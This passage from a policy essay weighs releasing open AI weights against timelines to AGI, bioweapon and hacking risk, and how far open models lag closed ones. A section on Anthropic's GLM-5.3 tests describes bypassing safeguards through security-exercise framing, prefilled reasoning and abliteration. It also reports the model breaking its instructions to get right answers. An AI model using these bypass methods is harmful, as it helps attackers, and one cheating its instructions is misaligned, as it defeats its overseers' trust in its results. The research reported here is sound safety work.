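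The worry became more concrete in June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic disabled access to them. Thorbecke pointed out in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that the order covered citizens of allied countries and even foreign members of Anthropic's own staff. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it would be a mistake for countries not to diversify. Access was later restored, but customers had learned that they could lose access to a hosted model because of a dispute they had no part in, whereas they would have kept an open model they had downloaded.

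The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, responded by launching an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. In its launch statement, reposted as *GLM-5.2 is Fully Open, Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone*, the company said the path to AGI "must never be enclosed by high walls". Zhipu had an obvious interest in saying so, and Thorbecke reports that its shares surged. But it still presented the prospect of AGI as a reason for openness.

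Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that open weights are not enough to democratise AI. Owners of large data centres still have an advantage when weights are public, and developers can stop publishing them. Developers will have the strongest motive to stop when a model can give its owner a decisive advantage. Open weights might therefore protect people from dependence on the weaker systems that precede AGI but not from a monopoly on AGI itself.

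Open models may still do some good by keeping more companies and researchers in the field until AGI arrives. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says one benefit of open models is that more organisations can do research without relying on a few rich technology firms, which may make extreme concentration less likely. A short timeline leaves less time for that competition to develop, but it also makes losing it more harmful.

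### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander is neutral on open weights mainly because of how he thinks politics works. His essay gives no date for AGI, but he helped write *AI 2027*, so he presumably thinks it could come soon. He argues that the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts eagerly, and often excessively, once they happen, citing the September 11 attacks, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face incident. In his view, anyone who demands precautions too early uses up goodwill and probably loses. He therefore wants to campaign in advance only about dangers for which the first warning would come too late.

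By that test, superintelligent takeover deserves a campaign now, because a clever AI would avoid alarming people until it was ready to win. Hacking doesn't, because if criminals use open models to break into companies, Alexander expects billions of dollars in damage, some lawsuits and then a panicked ban, long before the internet collapses. He would tell people he expects this and leave the ban to others, though he would still support good policies that happened to hurt open weights. Meanwhile, defenders would have a chance to prove him wrong, which he thinks is worth trying because open weights could do so much good.

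He reasons similarly about biological attacks. AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he expects governments to panic at that point and ban everything.

Alexander raises the objection he considers strongest, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempted attack while AI goes from helping attackers twofold to helping them a thousandfold. He replies that better AI should make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will probably get people's attention.

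Some invented numbers illustrate when the objection succeeds. Suppose the help that AI gives terrorists grows from twofold to thousandfold, which takes about nine doublings. This would take three years if the help doubled every four months, and nine months if it doubled every month. Suppose also that terrorists somewhere attempt a biological attack at random, once every two years on average. The chance of at least one attempt during the growth period is about 78% in the slower case and 31% in the faster one. Both figures rise if AI also encourages more attempts, as Alexander expects. But with rapid progress, AI's help could easily reach thousandfold before any attempt gives warning. This risk depends on how quickly the models improve, whatever the date of AGI.

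An attack would serve as a warning about AI only if investigators discovered that AI had helped, which is harder with open weights. Saxe explains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hackers who use a hosted frontier model risk exposing their methods and targets to defenders. Using a downloaded model removes that risk. Police might find the model on a seized computer, but no provider could alert them or hand over records, and an attack that killed two people might look like one carried out without AI.

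The ban that Alexander predicts would also leave published models in circulation. It could stop new releases, so its effect would depend on how dangerous open models had become by the time it became law. If passing the law took a year and the help these models gave terrorists doubled every four months, a twofold boost would grow to sixteenfold in that time. An American law also wouldn't bind the Chinese developers who publish many of the strongest open models.

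Alexander's reply about hacking is better than his reply about anthrax. Criminals attack computers every day, so they will soon use new hacking tools, and a ban on releasing weights prompted by hacking would also cover models that help with biology. His argument is convincing for cyberattacks, because people can survive an early attack and learn from it. For biology, it depends on governments responding to cyberattacks with such a ban, when they might instead just call for better passwords and software updates.

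He also relies on open models lagging behind closed ones. If companies learn to control their own systems, he expects those systems to have about six months to warn people and help them prepare for an uncontrolled open equivalent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. His estimate fits the current range, but the lag in hacking ability has shortened, so he may be too confident that it will stay at six months.

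### Greenblatt's calculation and his advice to campaigners

In a 2025 post, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects about 100,000 deaths a year from open models that can help amateurs make bioweapons, but he thinks releasing them probably does more good than harm.

The reason is the size of the disaster he hopes to prevent. He roughly estimates expected fatalities from AI takeover and related causes at 20%, or 1.6 billion deaths in a world of about eight billion people. One year of bioweapons deaths at his estimate is about 1/16,000 of that total, so publication would need to reduce the larger danger by only 0.006% to offset those deaths.

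This calculation is very sensitive to the net effect of open weights on takeover risk. Greenblatt accepts that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which could increase that risk. If this effect were slightly larger than the benefit to safety research, the same calculation would count heavily against release. His belief that the net effect is good may be reasonable, but a difference of a few thousandths of a percentage point is far too small to observe.

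Expecting AGI soon can even strengthen the case for releasing weights, the reverse of the usual connection. The bioweapons deaths accumulate each year, so if nothing else changed, two years of exposure before AGI would mean about 200,000 deaths and twenty years about two million. Someone who expects AGI soon would therefore expect fewer of these deaths. Outside researchers would also have less time to use the open models, so the benefit might shrink too. Greenblatt doesn't make this argument about dates, but it follows from treating the deaths as an annual harm and takeover as a later event.

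Even so, he thinks a company that published such a model on its own authority would be taking "a unilateral and aggressive action". He would feel differently if an impartial and legitimate body made the decision, and suggests a well-informed citizens' assembly.

But he also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against these releases. They would be picking a draining fight with the many supporters of open weights over models that, in his view, probably reduce the risk they care about most. He also doesn't think they should oppose a fairly harmless release to set a precedent for later ones. He would rather they press companies to keep their safety promises and describe the dangers honestly. He also wants firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and check who their customers are, which he thinks could remove most of the risk from models at this level.

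Greenblatt tolerates open weights only for models well short of AGI. He expects them to become harmful once models can considerably speed up AI research, or can copy and sustain themselves without human help. Alexander also doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run. So neither contradicts Zvi's narrower claim that nobody who cares about humanity's survival can consistently want to publish AGI itself. But their views show that someone can expect AGI soon without opposing earlier releases.

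People can also hold off on supporting regulation while they look for a better option. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* warns of grave dangers from open models, but its author doesn't support regulating them today. The author wants people to use the time before the risks become extreme to find out whether any alternative to regulation exists.

### Wanting limits without expecting AGI

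A model can help someone write malware or culture a virus without being able to do most human jobs, so a sceptic about AGI can still favour controls. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that government should review AI systems for safety before companies deploy them widely, much as it reviews new drugs. Such a review matters most for open weights, because their release is permanent. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, called in 2024 for a pause in open releases until developers met safety requirements. He worried about deepfakes, disinformation and help with weapons, and his case didn't rely on a forecast of AGI.

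A long timeline can strengthen the argument for limits, because the risk from open models builds up for longer before a superintelligent system could deal with it. Suppose that open models add a 0.1% chance of a major pandemic each year, slightly less than Greenblatt's estimate. The added chance is about 0.2% over two years, if AGI arrives in 2028, and about 2.5% over 25 years, if it arrives in 2050. Better vaccines and DNA screening would reduce the risk in later years, so 2.5% is an upper estimate if defences improve.

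The evidence from actual models is strongest for hacking. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 and found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison.

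Z.ai was more cautious with its next model. Baptista and Chen reported that the company would delay the public release of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen safeguards, and would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It released the model in August 2026. The company can restrict those functions only by leaving them out of the public version, because users can remove refusals from weights they have downloaded.

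### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The tests examined how well the model could build a complete software attack and how easily a user could get past its safeguards. Kumari (2026) describes both in detail in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

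One test used ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs a web page's code. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users because of its hacking ability, did so in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. On a separate internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program four times, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. The four successes suggest an ability that the earlier models lacked, though they are too few to give a precise rate.

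Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model in isolated computer environments. In one session it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. It worked for a day and needed less than an hour of human attention.

They then gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws and asked it to combine them. The model ran for eight hours, which cost $20.40 through Z.ai's service, and the researcher spent only 20 minutes on the task. The low price matters because an attacker could rent access without needing a data centre. However, an attacker who rents would lose the privacy of a downloaded model.

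The safeguards failed easily. GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request, but complied 64% of the time when the researchers framed it as an authorised security exercise. The rate rose to 92% when they wrote the beginning of the model's private reasoning for it. A version they made by "abliteration", which alters the weights to suppress refusals, complied every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, abliteration cut the refusal rate from over 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed about the same. Other developers had published their own altered versions within days of the release.

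Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks didn't work on Claude models with safeguards in place. Abliteration requires the weights, and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's, so for that attack the comparison shows that withholding weights prevents it, but doesn't show that Anthropic has trained Claude to resist tampering.

### How far to trust the report

Critics have noticed that Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. This conflict of interest is a good reason to look for confirmation of the warnings from someone else.

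There is some evidence on capability. CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier. According to Kumari, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking at that point and placed it about four months behind the American frontier. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, later found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks. In separate tests, the model broke its instructions to get the right answers. Such cheating can inflate a benchmark score, but it is less of a concern when researchers can run the finished attack and see whether it works.

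It is less clear how much damage this will do outside a laboratory. In June, before GLM-5.3 came out, a security specialist quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that many real-world AI-written attacks weren't very good, and that criminals' skill in using AI had not caught up with their ambitions. Attackers also use closed models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and political activists who used Claude in hacking operations over the previous six months. Anthropic could see and disrupt those operations, which no company can do when attackers run a downloaded model.

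Fasano and colleagues don't use an AGI date in their argument, so their evidence is useful even to someone who thinks AGI is forty years away. They accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Their evidence supports testing models for dangerous skills before release more strongly than it supports banning open weights. Kumari reports that Anthropic asked for independent government testing and better safeguards.

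### Beliefs that divide people more than timelines do

Kokotajlo and his critic argued about the same fictional future, with the same dates, but disagreed about open models. They differed over whether attackers with a year-old model could do serious damage if defenders had something much better.

The evidence on whether open weights favour attack or defence is mixed. Before models like GLM-5.3 became available to everyone, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That supports withholding a model for a while and sharing it selectively. But according to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the closed Claude models it tried first refused much of the work, so it turned to an open model. A scheme for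 verified defenders might have solved the problem without public weights, but only if Hugging Face had enrolled before the attack.

People also disagree about whom to trust. Anthropic can catch hackers because it can examine what they do with Claude, but someone who distrusts the company, or the government that can give it orders, may also see that power as a danger. Supporters of openness have interests of their own. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi notes that the chip maker Nvidia benefits when many organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Artzi still considers the arguments about pluralism and concentrated power important.

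Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Two people could agree that AGI will arrive in 2028, that open models will cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, and on the chance that a few companies would gain lasting control over everyone else without open models. They could still disagree about whether partial protection against that control justifies the deaths. Beliefs other than timelines can also change a person's mind. Alexander became less opposed to openness between 2015 and 2026, even as many forecasters came to think AGI was close, because his views on computing power and concentrated power had changed.

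## Does releasing weights bring AGI nearer or push it back?

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that what developers publish does not affect when AGI arrives. If publishing weights speeds up or slows down AI research, the date depends partly on release policy. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 has probably assumed that companies will go on releasing models much as they do now. To judge a ban on releases, that person would need a second forecast for a world with the ban.

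The second forecast might be almost the same as the first. A shift of three months would hardly show in a forecast as spread out as Halstead's for the Automated Coder. Three months could still matter to people racing to finish safety work, but it wouldn't turn a short timeline into a long one.

The direction of the effect also matters, because a person who fears that AGI will come too early has a reason to withhold weights if releases hasten AGI and to publish them if releases delay it.

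### More people building on the same model

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so most researchers could never make their own. Published weights let them build on a strong model anyway, and many do. The current version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Özcan and colleagues cite a GitHub report that found nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the site in 2024, 98% more than the year before.

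These figures measure activity, not progress towards AGI. A derivative may be just a compressed copy, or a version trained to answer questions about one company's products. Image generation is a better example of outsiders improving what a model can do. After Stable Diffusion's weights became public, outsiders worked out how to control the pose and layout of its pictures. With language models, they have mostly built tools and agents, software that lets a model run programs or work through a long task. They can build most of that on a hosted model, without access to its weights.

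Releasing weights lets thousands more people experiment with a model, but how much this speeds up AGI depends on what today's models still lack. Some people think these models are close to AGI and need only better software around them, in which case the extra experimenters might find what is missing. They will contribute much less if AGI needs far larger training runs.

### Techniques that spread to rivals

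Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* is the standard analysis of openness and speed. He mostly uses "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights as promptly as possible. He also considers openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, but he doesn't list weights.

A developer who publishes only weights gives away less than Bostrom had in mind. Rivals learn the model's architecture (how its parts connect), since they need it to run the model, but they don't learn how to train it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says the benefits of openness depend on how much else the developer shares. How much a release helps rivals depends on that too.

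Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models, describes in his Interconnects newsletter post *Kimi K3* how one technique spread through the industry. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated DeltaNet, a method that lets a model process long texts with less computation. Moonshot developed a similar method for Kimi, Alibaba moved Qwen to a related design, and by mid-2026 frontier models used the idea. Moonshot claims that its new architecture, along with better data and training methods, made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2.

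That is a large gain, and the idea spread in less than two years. But academics did much of the early work, and the idea spread through papers. A company can publish papers while keeping its weights private, so a ban on releasing weights wouldn't have prevented this.

Released weights make it cheaper to catch up. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which developers match the previous frontier by further training someone else's open model. The cost of doing so falls from tens of millions of dollars to about $5 million, while a new frontier training run costs $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. These figures are projections, but if the real gap is similar, catching up would bring AGI nearer only if it scared the leading developers into moving faster.

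### Tighter races

Bostrom expected a small increase in openness to have at most a modest effect on when advanced AI arrives. His main concern was that openness might make the race closer, so that developers would take less care in the final stages of development. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. As in Alexander's race between careful and careless developers, a leader may then lose the lead by stopping for six months to test a control method, or by building a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

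Developers in a race may not want to publish at all. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, work out when they would. In their model, each team's position in the race is:

position of team i = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + the sum of Δⱼᵢaⱼ over every rival j

Here dᵢ is how far the team's own research takes it, and aᵢ is 1 if it opens its model and 0 if it doesn't. δᵢ is what the team gains from the wider community by opening its model, through bug fixes, improvements and easier recruitment. Δⱼᵢ is what the team gains when rival j opens its model. Each team wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind.

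Suppose that three teams stand at 100, 95 and 80, and that opening earns any of them 4 points from the community. If the leader opens, the second team gains 6 points from its work, so the lead shrinks from 5 points to 3. If the last team opens, its work is worth only 1 point to the leader, and the gap between them narrows from 20 points to 17. The last team therefore publishes and the leader doesn't. (The numbers are invented, but Mladenovic and colleagues draw the same general conclusion, that teams far behind have more reason to open.)

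They treat open weights as partial openness, with aᵢ between 0 and 1. This reduces the community's contributions and what rivals learn by the same fraction, which may be wrong for weights. Outside developers get most of what they need from a finished model, while rivals learn little about how to train the next one. If so, releasing weights should appeal to more teams than their analysis implies.

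We can't use the model to determine whether openness brings AGI nearer, because it holds each team's own research fixed and lets openness add to it. If the gains from openness are positive, total progress is therefore always greatest when every team is open. Mladenovic and colleagues assumed those gains rather than measuring them. They also left out money, and a laboratory may do less research if a rival gives away a similar product.

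Sharing could even reduce racing. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes conditions in which leading countries share some discoveries with those behind, to discourage them from racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies' laboratories choosing how much computing power to spend on research during the takeoff from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Each wants to win the market and fears a catastrophe that would ruin all three, but considers only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. In the model, they complete the takeoff in 18 months, whereas a common rule that served their joint interests would extend it to 69 months.

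If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would make every laboratory's systems more dangerous, including its own. In the model, the laboratories then slow down to the 69-month pace without a rule requiring it. Gan took the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then set the strength of the competition so that his laboratories would race that fast. The 69 months therefore illustrates how long the takeoff could last. It is not a forecast, and it does not address when the takeoff starts.

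Bostrom and Gan disagree less than they seem to, because they have different degrees of openness in mind. If developers shared everything immediately, there would be no lead to compete for. Publishing the weights of a finished model shares only part of the work, and shares it late, which brings rivals closer together but leaves an advantage in being first. Gan himself notes that real releases come with a lag and that laboratories keep some research private, so today's releases are more likely to make a race closer than to end it.

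### Ball's argument that open weights slow the frontier

On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Dean Ball wrote in a post about it on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and equipment. Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI and used to work on AI policy in the White House. He was surprised that self-described accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, were so keen on open-weight models. onusoz (2026) reposted the full text.

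Ball reasoned that a company spends billions on training a frontier model and recovers the money from customers who will pay extra for the best. If a free model soon does nearly as well, customers pay less extra, and investors have less reason to fund the next training run. According to cloudmagazin (2026), he later said that open models did about as much as closed ones to spread AI to more users, but held back growth in what the best models can do.

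Many of Ball's critics missed that distinction. onusoz mocked the idea that openly sharing knowledge and science could slow progress. But Kimi K3's weights are mostly a finished product that competes with other products, and they contain much less of the science than a paper on how to train the model would. Zvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that Ball was talking about the capabilities of the largest frontier models, not about how widely people use AI.

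Lambert agreed with Ball's claim and gave two mechanisms. Strong open models reduce the profits that closed laboratories can invest in future models. They also lower what investors think those laboratories will eventually be worth, which makes it harder for the laboratories to raise money. He expects both effects to delay the most transformative AI, though not enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

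But Lambert thinks the delay is good for society because it gives people more time to solve hard problems. He also thinks open models leave a few laboratories with less power and make AI cheaper to adopt and easier to customise, though he expects adoption to take a long time because each business has to build agents for its own work.

If Lambert is right, the usual link between timelines and release is reversed, and someone who expects AGI soon and wants more time would have a reason to favour publishing weights. This would be an odd way to gain time, however, because the delay comes from giving everyone, including criminals, a model close to the frontier. The extra months would help only if defenders used them better than attackers did.

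### How strong is the brake?

Ball has a conflict of interest, since open models threaten the revenue of his employer, OpenAI. But he praised openness in 2024, long before he joined the company, and his argument implies that its lead may not last. The argument is weaker on the size of the effect.

The best closed model may keep much of its price even when open models compete with it. Zvi writes that for a large share of his use he would pay ten times as much for the leading closed models as for slightly older ones. Kimi K3 wasn't especially cheap to use, and Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling it because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports. While computing power is that scarce, an open model can't take all of a closed model's customers.

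A government might also pay for frontier research, which would then depend less on profit margins. Ball says that while he was in government, supporters of open models lobbied him for a federal data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models and give them away. He dislikes the idea of AI as a public service.

On the other hand, slowing the leading developers might also slow those who follow them. Zvi thinks China has deliberately let American laboratories go first, and that it would be slow and expensive for China to take the lead. If American companies cut back, Chinese developers would have less to follow.

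Whether releasing weights brings AGI nearer may depend on how many companies release them. Bostrom argued that a rule pushing every developer towards openness would lead fewer laboratories to repeat each other's work, but would also take away the monopoly profits that reward new ideas. He couldn't say which effect would be larger. He thought a single developer's decision to publish would plausibly speed up AI development, because it wouldn't reduce other developers' profits.

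Developers would still have some reasons to invest under a general rule. Copying an idea takes time, so whoever had it first gets a head start. Researchers like to work where they can publish. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights and still charges customers to run the models on its cloud.

Bostrom allowed for an exception that fits Kimi K3 well. He cited a 2003 model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which a philanthropist who gives inventions away can reduce growth by driving out too much commercial research. Bostrom was most confident that openness speeds progress when it concerns theory or general methods, and less confident when it concerns a product that competes directly with commercial ones. Moonshot released such a product, so Bostrom's paper supports Ball's argument more than its general conclusion suggests.

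Zvi's view is similar. He thinks open releases helped other developers catch up and that this mattered historically, but he expects lost profit to have a larger effect if every frontier developer had to publish its weights.

### Adding the two effects together

A made-up example shows how a release could bring AGI nearer or push it back. Suppose a leading laboratory makes 100 units of progress towards AGI each year, outsiders add 5, and AGI is 420 units away. Without a release, AGI arrives in four years.

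Suppose a rival now publishes a strong model, the laboratory's profits fall, and it cuts its research budget by 20%. Gan assumes that a laboratory must quadruple its research computing to double its pace, so the cut would lower its progress by only about 11%, to 89 units. Meanwhile, outsiders do more with the new model.

| Case | Laboratory | Outsiders | Total per year | Years to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
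| No release | 100 | 5 | 105 | 4.0 |
| Release, outside progress doubles | 89 | 10 | 99 | 4.2 |
| Release, outside progress grows fivefold | 89 | 25 | 114 | 3.7 |

The release delays AGI by about three months in the second case and brings it forward by nearly four in the third. The release has no net effect on timing if outside progress roughly triples, to 16 units.

Nobody has measured how much releasing weights speeds up or slows down progress toward AGI. Özcan and colleagues note that there are few studies of even the general economic impact of open-weight models. As for a slowdown, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared. That suggests pressure on the profits of laboratories selling premium models, but it doesn't show that any of them cut research.

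METR's study of Anthropic is, if anything, evidence against the view that releasing weights slows progress toward AGI. The speed-up it found covers the months when Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out, and a strong and immediate slowing effect should have shown up in that period. But Anthropic would have arranged much of its funding and computing power before those releases, and it might have sped up even more if they hadn't happened.

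The evidence that release speeds up progress at the frontier is no better. Counts of derivatives and projects don't show how much of that work reaches the leading laboratories. Gated DeltaNet is the clearest case of a technique that did reach them, but it spread through papers rather than through released weights. Bostrom's guess of a modest effect on AGI's arrival date still looks reasonable, at least for a single release. Alibaba announced its own large open model the weekend after Kimi K3, so the pressure on prices would probably have come a little later even if Moonshot had kept K3's weights private.

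A release also speeds up outsiders before it slows the laboratory. Outsiders can start building on a model the day they download it, but a laboratory that loses revenue already has its chips and may have raised money for the next year or two. Suppose, in the second case of the table, outside progress doubles at once but the laboratory's cut takes effect only after two years. If AGI was 18 months away, the release brings it forward by a little under a month, because AGI arrives before the cut. If it was four years away, the release changes almost nothing. If it was twenty years away, the release pushes it back by about a year, provided the effects last that long.

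The delays are invented too, and nervous investors could withdraw money faster than this. But the order of events seems likely, and it weakens Lambert's case for the people who most want it to be true. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 can't count on open weights to delay it, because labs have already raised most of the money for the training runs that matter.

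## How much time does withholding weights buy?

Keeping a model's weights private usually delays other people's access to its capabilities but doesn't prevent it. Another developer eventually publishes something as good, or someone steals the weights or distils a copy. How long that takes depends on how far behind the others are, which is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. Suppose two officials must decide whether a company may publish a model that writes malware, and one expects AGI in 2028 while the other expects it in 2050. If an equally capable open model will appear in four months anyway, both are deciding whether to delay access by four months. They need to know who would get the model sooner if it were released, and what defenders could do in those four months if it weren't.

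### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trailed the best models in the world by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. A previous analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

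"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of them. If they had required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag would have been six months.

The gap in scores averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. So thinking of the lag as four months of one company's progress underestimates it.

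Epoch AI also says the true lag may be longer, because closed laboratories don't always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag nearly eight months. Some of that difference may be spurious, because testers often keep their questions secret by running open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse.

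For hacking, the estimate of four to seven months comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these networks has about 20 machines, and attacking it requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lack the active defenders that a real attacker might face.

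AISI warns that these results don't show how far open models lag in other capabilities. It also declined to predict whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. CAISI still rated GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models. By August, GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so an open model took about four months to catch up on that test.

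The warning about other capabilities was sensible too. Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models on general benchmarks, but AISI and CAISI jointly tested it and found it far behind those models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

Later measurements mostly fall between two and seven months. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, calculated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Research listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, in September, and six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on hacking, in October. CAISI had put the same model only about four months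 behind, so even careful measurements of one skill in one model can differ by two to three months. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander relies on six months of warning, which is within the range, but a more cautious estimate would be shorter.

The shortest recent estimate of the lag between open and closed models comes from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who compares each open model with the first closed model to reach the same score. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights were released. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and Fable 5.1 was 93 days old. The lag is therefore shortest on release day and grows until the next good open model arrives.

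Raschka's method also starts from an open model and measures how far back a closed model reached the same level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses a similar method, put GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind the closed model it matched, although the best closed model at the time scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51. A laboratory with a new discovery needs to estimate how long others will take to reproduce it, and that time has varied a lot. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

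### Whose lag is it?

The four-month figure is the delay the leading closed laboratories gain by withholding weights while others keep publishing. It does not apply to Moonshot, which had the best open model. If Moonshot had kept Kimi's weights private, the public would have waited only for the next-best open developer to catch up, perhaps a matter of weeks. A rule that stopped every developer from publishing could delay public access by much more than four months, because the lag depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their best work.

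Many people wait longer than the headline lag because they can't run the best open models on their own hardware. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. An amateur who wants a private copy on a home computer may therefore have to wait several times as long as a criminal group with a server cluster. Amateurs can avoid the extra wait by renting an open model online, but they lose the privacy of running it at home.

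Daniel Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes these differences the centre of a mathematical model. A laboratory has already built an AI that is useful for both attack and defence, and must decide how to release it. The decision affects three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the weights, distil a hosted version, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model.
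- Defenders, such as small organisations and the maintainers of shared software, often lack those routes.
- Opportunists would misuse a model that was easy to get but have little ability to find a substitute.

While the weights stay private, Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ per year. The chance that a group has found one after *t* years is:

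1 − e^(−λt)

The average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and defenders 0.70, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Publishing the weights raises everyone's chance of access to 100% immediately, so what a release adds for each group is whatever remained of the 100%. After one year:

| Group | Chance of a substitute if weights stay private | Added by release |
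|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1 − e^(−0.95) = 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 1 − e^(−0.70) = 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunists | close to 0% | nearly 100 points |

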